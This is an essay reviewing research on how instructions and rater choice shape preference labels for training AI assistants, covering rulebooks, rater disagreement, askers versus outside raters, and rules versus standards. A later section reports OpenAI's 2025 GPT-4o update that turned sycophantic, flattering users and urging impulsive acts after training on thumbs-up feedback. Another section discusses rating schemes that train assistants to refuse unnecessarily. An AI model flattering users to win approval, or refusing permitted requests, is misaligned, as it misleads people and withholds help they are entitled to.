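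Small gaps in instructions can cause a lot of disagreement. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes rules that clinicians helped write for mental-health chatbots. In a pilot, the two raters' disagreements about one check all came from two questions of definition, which a clinician later settled in writing. In interviews for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), one expert recalled guidelines that referred to "relevant" pedestrians without strictly defining the word, so people interpreted it differently.

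Filling a gap in the rulebook makes raters more consistent, but the added rule can still work against the user. The mental-health raters also had to decide whether a number counts when someone quotes it only to argue against a target. They kept the cautious reading, which counts it, and the project recorded that choice as revisable. A chatbot could presumably then lose marks for naming a harmful target to talk somebody out of it.

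The gaps in a rulebook are a weak argument for minimal instructions, because minimal instructions leave nearly everything to the rater. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that many teams give raters too little instruction, especially when the raters are experts, and hope that the reward model will learn the experts' criteria from their choices. But even experts sometimes judge citations lazily or by rules of thumb.

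A list does more harm if it stops raters from reporting anything that isn't on it. This is a reason to keep an open-ended question about harm in general, like the one in Sparrow.

### Whose priorities does a rule serve?

The companies that write the rules have their own interests, such as avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity. Sparrow's rule against specific legal advice would penalize a reply that told a tenant whether an eviction notice was valid. That may protect the tenant, because an early chatbot could easily get the law wrong, but it also protects the company. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer might prefer a careful answer with a warning, but raters who apply the rule as written can't express that preference.

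Minimal instructions don't remove the company's interests, since raters may guess what it wants. They also replace the company's priorities with the raters' own. The best reply to the worry that a rulebook reflects its authors' priorities is that people can at least read it. Röttger and colleagues argue that written guidelines create accountability, because others can "review, challenge and disagree with" the belief that raters are applying. For example, critics can object to either of InstructGPT's two orders of priority because OpenAI described both, whereas researchers have to infer the private standards of Anthropic's early raters from their clicks.

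This argument only works if people outside the company can see the rules. Röttger and colleagues mention 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which the public learned about in 2021 from a whistleblower. A confidential rulebook is still easier for colleagues or a court to examine than the habits of a group of raters, but users can't challenge it.

Publishing the rules also doesn't make them fair. Somebody has to decide which belief the guidelines will express, and Röttger and colleagues warn that minority beliefs can be disregarded if marginalized people take no part in that decision. A company can make this mistake as easily in a one-sentence instruction as in a 300-page rulebook.

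### Ticking features and judging the whole

Designers often try to make a standard more objective by dividing it into features that raters can check, as OpenAI did with its yes-or-no questions for InstructGPT. Presumably, a company can tell from the raters' answers whether a reply broke a rule.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They invented a dress code for an office or school, a school meal policy, a dog policy for apartment buildings, and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 photos or comments and had two groups of Mechanical Turk workers label them. Twenty people from each group judged every item.

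People in the "descriptive" group said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a person ticked any of the three features. People in the "normative" group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their verdict. Logically, both methods should produce the same verdicts.

The descriptive group, which ticked features, produced more violations under all four codes. For the average item, the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the groups by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by about 20 points for meals and dogs. The groups' verdicts differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, and on 63% of the meals that the descriptive group had disagreed about.

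The researchers checked several other explanations. They described the setting to a third group that ticked features, since an outfit that shows a lot of skin for an office may not seem revealing for a party, but this group's verdicts still differed from the normative group's. Asking for the reasons before the verdict made no significant difference, nor did asking whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it broke it. One mistaken tick was enough to produce a violation, which may explain part of the gap, but people in the normative group also reported 11 of the 12 features less often.

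Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could hurt someone. A person may readily describe a skirt as short but hesitate to say that its wearer has broken the dress code. The researchers leave open which method is correct, but ticked features work poorly for reproducing human verdicts. Models trained on them wrongly reported violations more often than models trained on verdicts, and the loss of accuracy was as large as from adding 20 to 40% label noise or removing at least half of the training data.

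None of the codes concerned a chat assistant. If raters of assistants behave the same way, a company that infers violations from the features raters tick will train its assistant to be more cautious than those raters think the rule requires, and users will get unnecessary refusals. The codes had only three features each, so length wasn't the problem. The normative group had a written rule, so the experiment isn't an argument against written rules. It supports showing raters the rule and asking whether the reply broke it, as the Sparrow team did.

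### Examples that narrow the data

Instructions can also affect which requests end up in the data. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined the instructions for 14 datasets of test questions written by crowdworkers. On average, 73% of the sample questions in a dataset's instructions followed a single pattern, and so did 61% of the questions workers then wrote. For one dataset, about 36% of the samples began with "What is the name", as did roughly 59% of the workers' questions.

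Some tasks might naturally produce repetitive questions, so the researchers also had ten people write questions for two of the tasks, with and without samples to look at.

| | With samples | Without samples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the duration of events that used "how long" | 68% | 38% |
| Questions about names and references that used "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |
| Different patterns in the duration questions | 4 | 10 |
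| Different patterns in the reference questions | 5 | 9 |

Ten people is a small sample, but the effect was large. A model trained on such repetitive data can generalize poorly. One trained only on arithmetic questions like "how many yards" or "how many field goals" scored 76 out of 100 on new questions of that kind and 32 on others. A model trained on the whole dataset showed no such gap, so the repetition did the most harm when the model saw little else.

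These workers were writing questions, not judging answers, so the finding applies most directly to projects like Anthropic's, in which raters made up their own requests after reading eight sample tasks. If many of them wrote variations on the samples, the assistant would have been trained less on other things users want. Parmar and colleagues didn't test whether examples also narrow people's judgments, though examples could have that effect. For instance, a rater who has seen a made-up 70% figure in a bad answer about pets might start to distrust accurate statistics. But the annotated pictures in the surgical experiment made raters more accurate, so the risk is a poor reason to leave examples out.

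Simply adding more examples doesn't seem to help. In five of the 14 datasets, the pattern was even more common in the workers' questions than in the instructions' examples, and those five sets of instructions had relatively many examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend varying the examples, for instance by showing each worker a different random selection from a growing pool.

### Users who want different things

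If two users would want different answers to the same request, a rule that makes all raters choose the same answer will fail one of them. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, list "detailed guidelines help" among seven myths about human labeling. In their experience, more precise guidelines remove disagreement without improving quality, because they force people to give answers they may not believe.

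Aroyo and Welty worked on tasks in which people read a sentence and label how two things in it are related. One sentence says that Monica Lewinsky has come somewhere to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital. An official guideline told labelers to assume that geographic relations don't change, so they had to record that she was located in the capital, although one clear reading is that she had left. Another sentence says that people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus because antibiotics were scarce. Some workers thought it meant that antibiotics treat typhus, and others that they prevent it. Aroyo and Welty regard this disagreement as useful evidence that the sentence is vague.

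They support their claim about guidelines with examples, not with an experiment that varied the guidelines. The Lewinsky case shows only that a bad rule can produce consistent mistakes. But their point about vagueness applies to assistants. The question about ibuprofen doesn't specify which blood pressure tablets the person takes. If a rule told raters to assume the most common kind, they would agree more, and the records would no longer show that the question was unclear. People who take a different tablet might then get the wrong advice.

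*Diverging Preferences* examined why raters disagree about assistants' replies. Raters favoured different replies in 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of the pairs that raters disagreed on to look for causes. The table gives the most common causes, and a pair could have several.

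| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings for a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | Told to pretend to be a database server, one reply describes itself and the other displays a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
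| Errors | A wrong method for a mathematical problem | 14% | 24% |
| How to refuse | Declining to answer or challenging the question's premise | 20% | 0% |

The researchers concluded that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. That is probably true of the bean recipes. But the researchers could only record errors they noticed, and raters may prefer a long answer partly because they missed a mistake in it. Identifying the causes also takes judgment, and when three of the researchers labeled the same pairs, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6.

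Some apparent differences in taste are differences in how raters understood the question. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that genuine differences in taste may justify personalized assistants, while different readings of "helpful" call for better instructions. They suggest checking whether a rater gives the same answer later, or when the question is reworded. If someone gives very different ratings to the same routine greeting, they probably don't have a preference about it that a company should respect.

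Minimal instructions don't protect minority preferences either. *Diverging Preferences* tested whether a small gap between an ordinary reward model's scores for two replies could identify the pairs that had strongly divided raters. The AUC was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority verdict didn't help. The models scored one reply clearly higher whether or not raters had agreed. Reward models that also estimated how much raters would vary did better, with an AUC of up to 0.65.

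With an ordinary reward model, then, one side loses whether the majority of raters decides, as under minimal instructions, or whoever wrote the rule does, as under a rulebook. A rulebook has the further drawback of removing the disagreement from the labels, so anyone who later wants to build an assistant that adapts to different users will find no record of their differences in the data. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025, criticize the habit of treating disagreement as noise, which they call the "consensus trap".

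A rule can favour different kinds of answers for different users. An instruction to match the user's apparent knowledge would favour a simple explanation of Schrödinger's cat for someone who has just overheard the term, and a technical one for a physics student. This instruction is hardly longer than "prefer simple explanations" and serves both users better.

### What raters believe about the model

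Instructions usually describe a good answer in more detail than they describe what the model can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that raters' beliefs about the model's abilities affect their choices. Suppose a driverless car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who sees it drive the cliff road perfectly may prefer that route. But if the trained car can't always drive that well, preferring the longer road would be safer.

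To test whether such beliefs matter, the researchers showed some people a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both cars in each pair drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. The study had 259 participants. After attention checks, the researchers analysed 46 from each group and used only answers given with extreme confidence.

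People who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015). The effect was small by the usual convention. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who had seen the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely to lean towards caution. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't establish whether good or bad impressions have more influence.

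In a separate simulation, the researchers trained a program to cross a grid with dangerous squares. When the program moved reliably, preferences from a simulated rater who knew this produced an average score of 7.9, compared with 3.5 from one who expected half of its moves to be random. When half of its moves were random, preferences from the rater who expected this produced an average of −7.4, compared with −8.5 from the one who assumed perfect control. Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four conditions.

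Nobody in the experiment judged a chat assistant, but a similar problem seems likely for raters who do. A rater who believes a model is good at medicine may reward a confident answer about doses, and training may then encourage the model to answer just as confidently when it is wrong. A few sentences about what the model can't do, like Anthropic's note that its assistant had no internet access, would add little length to a rulebook.

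Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about known limitations or regularly showing them what the current model does. They warn that the examples must be representative, because a company could otherwise hide failures and steer raters towards the preferences it wants.

### More rules don't remove judgment

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how much a list of principles leaves to the rater's judgement. They borrowed the idea of discretion from legal theory, where judges have to weigh competing principles. For any pair of replies, the principles may be in consensus, meaning at least one favours a reply and none favours the other. They may also conflict or all be indifferent.

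In the ibuprofen example, "avoid harm" and "refer people to experts" both favour the short answer. If the designer adds "reduce the patient's anxiety", which favours the long one, the rater has to choose between principles. Buyl and colleagues point out that this is a general problem. Adding principles leaves fewer pairs where no principle favours either answer, but probably creates more conflicts. Making principles more specific can reduce the conflicts, but may leave more pairs that no principle covers.

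The researchers applied 21 principles from another project to two safety datasets, Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o judged which reply each principle favoured. The principles conflicted on 15 to 20% of pairs. In those cases, Anthropic's raters tended to side with principles such as rejecting conspiracy theories or cruelty, but no principle always won.

When there was a consensus, human raters went against it 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data. In the other dataset, the figure was 14% for both overall preference and safety, and 20% for helpfulness. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which is too harsh. The raters had never received these principles, and a "consensus" could consist of one principle that favored a response and 20 that favored neither. A rater might well have had a good reason that wasn't on the list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some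 pairs. As a rater, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but the consensus came from its own judgments.

The conflicts between principles are better evidence about rulebooks because they don't depend on what the raters chose. A designer could resolve some of them by ranking the principles, though raters using a ranking like InstructGPT's still have to weigh some trade-offs themselves.

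### What length makes worse

Most of these losses could occur even in a one-page document. A rule that favours the company, a badly framed question, repetitive examples and a single preferred style for every user are problems of content. Length causes separate problems when raters can't read, remember or find what they need.

In the interviews about perception systems, one expert complained that people shouldn't have to read 140 pages to understand the guidelines. Others blamed overcomplicated instructions for inconsistent labels, especially under time pressure. Aroyo and Welty found that workers doing small online tasks won't read long, complex guidelines. The guidelines behind the Lewinsky example took more than a year to write, while simpler instructions greatly shortened the design period.

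Röttger and colleagues favour detailed guidelines when the aim is to apply one standard, but add that raters need enough time to consult the guidelines for each item. If a company doubles the length of its rulebook but pays the same for each comparison, raters have a reason to ignore the extra pages.

Longer lists also contain more rules that don't apply to a given case. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) compare using such rules to a judge applying traffic laws to a cybercrime. They also note that a short fixed list may not cover the variety of requests. They had a language model do the rating, and trained a second model to choose the five most relevant of 100 rules for each pair of responses. Human raters with a long manual have to choose the relevant rules themselves, and a rule can't help the user if the rater overlooks it.

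## Does it help if the rater is the person who asked?

Anthropic gave its helpfulness raters less instruction than OpenAI gave its raters, and also had them judge replies to their own requests (first-party rating). InstructGPT's raters mostly judged replies to strangers' requests (third-party rating). Either difference could affect the labels, and the two are independent. For example, people who click thumbs-up in ChatGPT judge replies to their own requests without any instructions. Hosking and colleagues' first group judged replies to other people's requests with almost no instructions, while Google's search raters judge results for other people's queries using a long manual.

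Anthropic's design is also a weaker form of first-party rating than it looks, because Anthropic paid people to think of requests, and many of them presumably had no use for the answers. A rater who makes up a question about a tenancy dispute, without being in one, knows little about the need beyond what is written in the question.

### The same instruction for askers and strangers

Chouldechova and Mease (2013) made the cleanest comparison, using Google's search engine, in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*. Paid raters in the United States picked 23,530 queries from their own search histories. Each query's owner and five randomly chosen raters then saw the query with two sets of ten results. They all got the same instruction, to pick the set "you would prefer if you were the user issuing the query", and nothing on the screen showed whose query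 it was.

In five experiments, the researchers made one of the two sets by degrading Google's ranking, so the other set was meant to be better. The table shows how many raters it would take to establish that it was.

| How the worse set differed | Owners needed | Others needed | Were owners significantly better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results 42–50 in place of results 12–20 | 19 | 24 | Yes |
| Two high results swapped with two lower ones | 191 | 322 | Yes |
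| Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 | No |
| Result 21 inserted in the middle of results 12–20 | 1,381 | 1,545 | No |
| Results for the query without its third word | 24 | 43 | Yes |

The last experiment used queries of at least five words. For "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty", the worse set of results came from a search without "Mastercard". The query's owner presumably knew whether that word mattered.

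Owners favored the better set slightly more than other raters did in all five experiments. On a scale from −1 (everyone picks the worse set) to +1 (everyone picks the better one), the difference was between 0.003 and 0.049. Even a difference this small can save many labels when the two sets are hard to tell apart.

The first experiment largely rules out familiarity as an explanation for part of the owners' lead. Owners had already seen Google's results for their queries, but both sets differed from Google's usual results in every position except the first. The researchers also defined the better set by Google's own ranking, which is a harder problem. Owners matched that ranking more often, but that isn't quite the same as choosing what was best for them.

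A sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering. Third-party raters disliked it, while the queries' owners and users in live traffic were roughly neutral. Chouldechova and Mease couldn't reveal what the change was, so outsiders can't check the result. In a case like this, though, third-party ratings might lead a company to drop a change that users would accept.

First-party rating was also awkward to organize. Google can't trace the people behind logged queries and ask them to rate results, and raters who supply their own queries eventually leave. These raters also choose which queries to share. The queries they shared had about half as many spelling mistakes as a random sample of Google's US queries, so they might contain too few misspellings to tune a search engine well.

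### Invented needs and written ones

Older research found much less advantage in having written the request. At TREC, a series of public evaluations of search systems run by the US standards agency NIST, assessors wrote search topics and then judged which documents were relevant. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) compared different assessors' judgments of the same documents. For one year's topics, Webber gives kappas of 0.45 and 0.51 between the topic's author and two other assessors, and 0.47 between those two. If the other two assessors had misunderstood the topics in the same way, they would probably have agreed with each other more than with the author.

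Voorhees also found that the choice of assessor hardly affected how search systems ranked against each other. The usual measure of agreement between rankings is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. NIST gives an average of 0.938, which means that about 97% of pairs of systems stayed in the same order (if there were no ties). Webber finds this unsurprising as long as assessors' disagreements are unrelated to the differences between systems. He warns that assessors who just look for keywords would favour systems that do the same. In the terms of the earlier model, shared error may change the ranking even though personal noise does not.

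A more recent test used less explicit requests. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight search researchers relabel short passages for queries averaging eight words, with no description of what the searcher wanted. The new labels agreed poorly with the original ones but ranked the systems similarly (tau was 0.897). Some systems still dropped substantially, so a company can't assume from a stable overall ranking that its own system would keep its place.

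The TREC result may apply less to real users than it seems to. The assessors who wrote the topics had made them up for an evaluation, much as Anthropic's raters made up requests, so they had little private knowledge that the outsiders lacked. The outsiders had also written topics of their own and knew the job.

*A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics* (Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues, 2016) used real information needs instead. Twenty people, mostly staff and students at the University of Sheffield, each described two searches they had recently done or were about to do. They explained why they wanted the information and what would make a page relevant, in about 86 words on average. For eight of these people, five others judged the same pages.

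Outsiders agreed with the asker 79% of the time. They agreed 84% of the time on questions with a single answer, such as the year the original Vienna State Opera House was finished, and 75% on open ones, such as what led to the recession that began in 2008.

The majority verdict of five outsiders matched the asker's verdict 79% of the time, the same as a single outsider's. If the outsiders had made errors independently and equally often on every page, the majority would have matched about 93% of the time. The shortfall probably arose because some pages were borderline for everybody, and the asker could easily have judged them differently. A shared misunderstanding is less likely, because the outsiders agreed with each other no more than they agreed with the asker.

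The askers knew more about their own topics, typically rating their knowledge at 6 out of 7, while outsiders rated theirs at 1. They could also consider whether a page told them anything new, which outsiders couldn't know. Outsiders reopened the description about three times as often, and one said it could be "really hard to work out what they wanted". One participant accepted a page because it was interesting, although it lacked the film release dates that the search was for.

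A written account of what the asker wanted may have made up for much of this disadvantage. Sakai, Tao and colleagues, in *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, cite a 2008 study in which statements of intent written by experts improved non-experts' shallow and inaccurate labels. Google's rulebook and InstructGPT's definitions can't replace such statements, because they describe what users want in general. A rater who sees only "start with where" needs to know what this user was trying to write. Two sentences from the user might help more than another ten pages of rules, though none of these studies tested that on chat assistants.

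### Searchers' own labels as the standard

*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft used searchers' own judgments to check those of other labelers. Employees, contractors and members of the public labeled results as good, neutral or bad during or soon after their own searches, which yielded about 2.5 million pairs of results for Bing in about ten languages. The researchers then measured how often other labelers preferred the result that the searcher had preferred.

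| Labeler | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers |
|---|---|
| Best crowd workers, with training and close oversight | +19% |
| Microsoft employees, mainly scientists and engineers working on measurement | +24% |
| GPT-4 with the best prompt | +28% |

The gap between the two groups of crowd workers suggests that third parties can learn to predict what searchers prefer, which is encouraging for anyone who writes instructions. But Microsoft had also recruited the better group specially for this kind of work, so training may not explain the whole gap.

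Thomas and colleagues give an example of an error that more labels can't fix. Some people type a query to reach a particular website, and third-party raters who don't realize this won't reward the search engine for finding it. Google's manual has a rule for such queries. Thomas and colleagues describe the traditional way to improve labels as studying real searchers, turning the findings into guidelines and training raters to follow them. Such guidelines give third-party raters some of the asker's knowledge.

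This method treats the searcher as right by definition and counts any disagreement as the other labeler's error. It is a sensible way to find out what people wanted, but it can't show when they were mistaken. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that searchers can "be swayed by distracting captions or unreliable results", and that Microsoft staff's review of the collection only adds another human to the loop.

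Askers make mistakes even about what they wanted. Sakai and colleagues wrote 50 search topics and judged about 207 pages for each. Two outsiders judged the same pages. The researchers later rechecked 218 pages that they had rejected but both outsiders had accepted, and changed their minds about 47% of them. They noted that they didn't know how they had missed many of the pages they now considered highly relevant.

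The researchers re-examined only the pages where they were most likely to have erred, so this doesn't mean that askers are wrong half the time. They also knew that outsiders had accepted those pages, which may have swayed them. But the result undermines the idea that an asker's first label is definitive. The two groups of outsiders also differed a lot. Under one common measure of quality, the ranking of search systems based on one group's labels was similar to the ranking based on the askers' labels (tau 0.74), while the other group's was less similar (0.49). Sakai and colleagues concluded that outsiders' motivation and training may matter more than whether the rater is the asker.

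### Live users of chat assistants

Users of chat assistants often have real needs, but they usually rate replies quickly and with hardly any guidance. On Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena, visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. This is close to the simplest form of preference comparison. Some visitors are probably testing the models with questions that don't interest them, so their needs may be as artificial as those of Anthropic's raters.

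In 2024, the site's researchers estimated how much style affected the votes by adding differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model, alongside the two models' scores. Length had by far the largest effect, and several models moved up or down once the researchers adjusted for style. Longer answers may contain more of what people want, so the effect isn't necessarily all error. But these voters were judging answers to their own questions, so the preference for length among paid raters isn't just a result of judging answers for strangers.

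OpenAI learned about the limits of user feedback in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model's sycophancy, which included flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

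The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it also found that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. It believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Thumbs data may not have been the only cause. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company called its account an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects.

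OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial and the new reward signal both relied on users' immediate reactions, so a taste for flattery could sway both.

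OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests before launch measured it. The expert testers knew the Model Spec well and had been told to use their own judgment, but OpenAI gave what they noticed less weight than the users' approval.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Delaying the rating should help when the consequences of an answer become obvious. Someone who quits a job on the model's enthusiastic advice may feel differently about that advice a month later. Delay helps less when users never find out that an answer was wrong, or don't connect the harm with the answer.

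### Knowing the need and knowing the subject

Knowing what a person wanted is different from knowing the subject they asked about, and one study of search makes it possible to roughly separate the two. In *Relevance assessment*, Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008) compared "gold" judges, who were experts and had written the topics, with "silver" judges, who were experts but hadn't written them, and "bronze" judges, who were neither experts nor topic writers. Going from gold to silver removes authorship, and going from silver to bronze removes expertise.

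Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues (2016), in *Assessors Agreement*, measured how the choice of rater affected rankings of search systems. When silver labels replaced gold ones, the tau between the rankings was 0.96 on one quality measure and 0.94 on another. With bronze labels it was 0.73 and 0.66, so around one pair of systems in six changed places. The rater's expertise seems to have mattered much more than having asked the question. Soboroff and colleagues still preferred gold judges but thought bronze judges might be able to stand in for them, with some caution about how systems compare.

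Palotti and colleagues found a similar problem in medicine. Their queries came from people who had seen pictures or videos of a medical condition and typed what a patient might search for. One query, for a case of Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a dangerous infection spread by ticks, was "many red marks on legs after traveling from us". Paid medical students judged the pages first, and laypeople then judged many of the same pages.

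Using the laypeople's labels changed the rankings considerably, with tau between 0.67 and 0.75. The paid students had considered whether a page supported the correct diagnosis, while laypeople and untrained, unpaid medical students focused more on whether it matched the words of the query. When the question was whether a patient would understand the page, the choice of group made no difference to the rankings.

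A real patient with those red marks would be in the laypeople's position. The patient could judge whether a page was easy to understand, and would know things they hadn't typed, such as when the marks appeared. But they couldn't judge whether the page pointed to the right disease, since they were searching to find that out.

Askers therefore need different instructions from third-party raters. A third-party rater needs help working out what the user wanted. An asker already knows that, but may need to be told to check facts, distrust flattery and not reward an answer for sounding sure. This is why Anthropic's advice about invented statistics and made-up websites was useful even though its raters had written the requests themselves.

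The person who asked about ibuprofen knows which blood pressure tablets they take, so unlike a paid rater, they could see at once that an answer about a different kind was useless. But they asked because they didn't know what ibuprofen does to the kidneys when taken with those tablets, so they couldn't judge whether the answer was right about that.

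## How can a design combine written rules with raters' judgment?

Few raters have both the asker's private knowledge and a pharmacist's or lawyer's expertise. A designer can write down what most raters don't know and let them judge what they can see for themselves. Lawmakers face a similar choice between settling cases in advance and leaving them to a judge, and legal theory helps explain when each approach is worth its drawbacks.

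### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers set before people act, from standards, whose content a court sets afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. By this distinction, "which answer is more helpful?" is a standard, because the rater works out what it requires only after seeing the answers.

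Kaplow treats the level of detail as separate from the choice between rules and standards, so the length of a set of instructions doesn't show how much it leaves to raters. OpenAI's one-sentence cap on the accuracy score of any summary with an unsupported statement is a rule. Google's 182 pages of instructions contain many standards, since Google repeatedly asks raters to use their judgment.

Rules usually cost more to write but less to apply, because somebody works out the right answer once, in advance. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, considers both kinds of cost. If a rule costs F to write and saves s each time someone applies it, it pays for itself after F/s cases. Suppose a pharmacist spends ten hours writing a page about painkillers and blood pressure tablets, and the page saves raters 15 minutes of checking per comparison. If the pharmacist's time costs three times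 as much per hour as a rater's, the page pays for itself after 120 comparisons.

That calculation leaves out mistakes. A rule can cover cases it shouldn't or miss cases it should cover. For example, a rule that requires recommending a doctor might also apply to questions about splinters. Both problems get worse as cases become more varied, so rules work best for frequent, similar cases.

Raters also give no reasons when they click, so each new rater starts from the same vague question. A legal standard, by contrast, gradually gains rules because judges give reasons that later judges can follow.

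### A dizzy spell and a Valentine's card

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) includes one request that suits rules and another that mostly doesn't. In the first, someone who got dizzy and couldn't see after standing up too quickly asks what is wrong. OpenAI's preferred reply explains that a sudden drop in blood pressure typically causes this, mentions dehydration and medicines as possible reasons, suggests standing up slowly, and describes when to see a doctor. The rejected reply only gives a diagnosis.

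Many people ask this question, and the relevant facts are much the same for most of them, but most raters don't know those facts. A doctor could write three requirements for the reply: it should mention medicines as a possible cause, list the symptoms that need medical attention, and not give a diagnosis. A rater could check these without medical training, but would still have to judge whether the reply was clear and suitably calm.

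In the other request, someone wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband. OpenAI prefers a reply asking about shared memories to a finished card full of general endearments, and treats this as an example of asking a clarifying question when a request is "markedly unclear". But a person who has to leave for dinner in ten minutes may well prefer a draft they can edit, and Anthropic's early raters tended to favour direct advice over clarifying questions.

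A rule that every romantic card should mention a memory would suit some couples and embarrass others. The card's quality depends on facts that only the sender has, so a standard works better than a rule, ideally with the sender applying it. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and a romantic card is an extreme case. A rule against inventing memories would still help, because any rater can check the card against the request, and a charming invention might otherwise win.

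Designers can therefore choose between rules and standards separately for each aspect of the reply that matters, instead of making one choice for the whole request.

### Separate guidelines for separate aims

When Meta trained Llama 2, an openly available family of models, in 2023, it gave raters separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. Raters wrote a request and compared two replies using one set of guidelines. Bomb-making instructions, for example, could count as helpful under the first set and unsafe under the second. Raters recorded which reply they preferred and by how much, and on safety tasks they also recorded whether each reply was safe.

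Meta trained a separate reward model on each kind of label. To train the assistant, it used the safety score if the request had been flagged as risky or the reply's safety score was low, and the helpfulness score otherwise. A very helpful reply therefore couldn't make up for being unsafe, as it could when Sparrow's designers added their scores together. Each of Meta's reward models predicted its own kind of label better than the other model did, which suggests that raters were applying two standards. This doesn't show that the assistant served users better than one trained on a single set of labels would have.

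Later open projects have separated the aims in other ways. The BeaverTails project asked about safety and preference in separate steps. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA filtered out potentially unsafe material beforehand and told raters to skip any that remained. They also had raters skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, whatever the user's purpose. Raters could then concentrate on helpfulness, but they would have skipped both the dizzy spell and the ibuprofen question. A company training an assistant on this dataset would need another source of medical judgments.

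### Named qualities, an overall choice and a reason

NVIDIA's raters score each reply from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. They tick boxes for faults, such as missing information or an unwarranted refusal, and write two to ten sentences to justify the helpfulness score. Then they choose between the replies on a six-point scale, or mark both as invalid, and explain the choice in a sentence or two. They can use a search engine to check facts but can't use AI tools.

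Wang and colleagues rank the qualities for the final choice:

| Priority | Quality | How it affects the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overall helpfulness | The choice and its strength should match the difference in these scores |
| 2 | Correctness | Doing what the user asked comes before factual accuracy, and serious errors outweigh numerous ones |
| 3 | Clarity | The more readable reply generally wins |
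| 4 | Length | Matters only if the replies are tied on everything above |
| 5 | Complexity | Matters only if the replies are tied on everything above |

The top item is a standard, under which a perfectly helpful reply fits "the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". Raters decide what that means after going through the narrower questions. The researchers use worked examples to settle some difficult points. In one, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One reply names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while another names England and gets the date and city right. Raters should prefer the first, even though it has more errors, because the user mainly wanted to know the winner.

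Putting the user's request ahead of factual accuracy is riskier for the user's informed interest. Suppose someone asks for ten tips on storing food, and one reply gives ten, including a dangerous one, while another gives nine good ones. The overall helpfulness score should favour the second reply, but only if the rater recognizes the danger.

An ordinary reward model isn't trained on most of this information. The researchers average the three most similar preference labels, round the result and train on that. They give more weight to stronger preferences, so a pair labeled "much better" counts three times as much as one labeled "slightly better".

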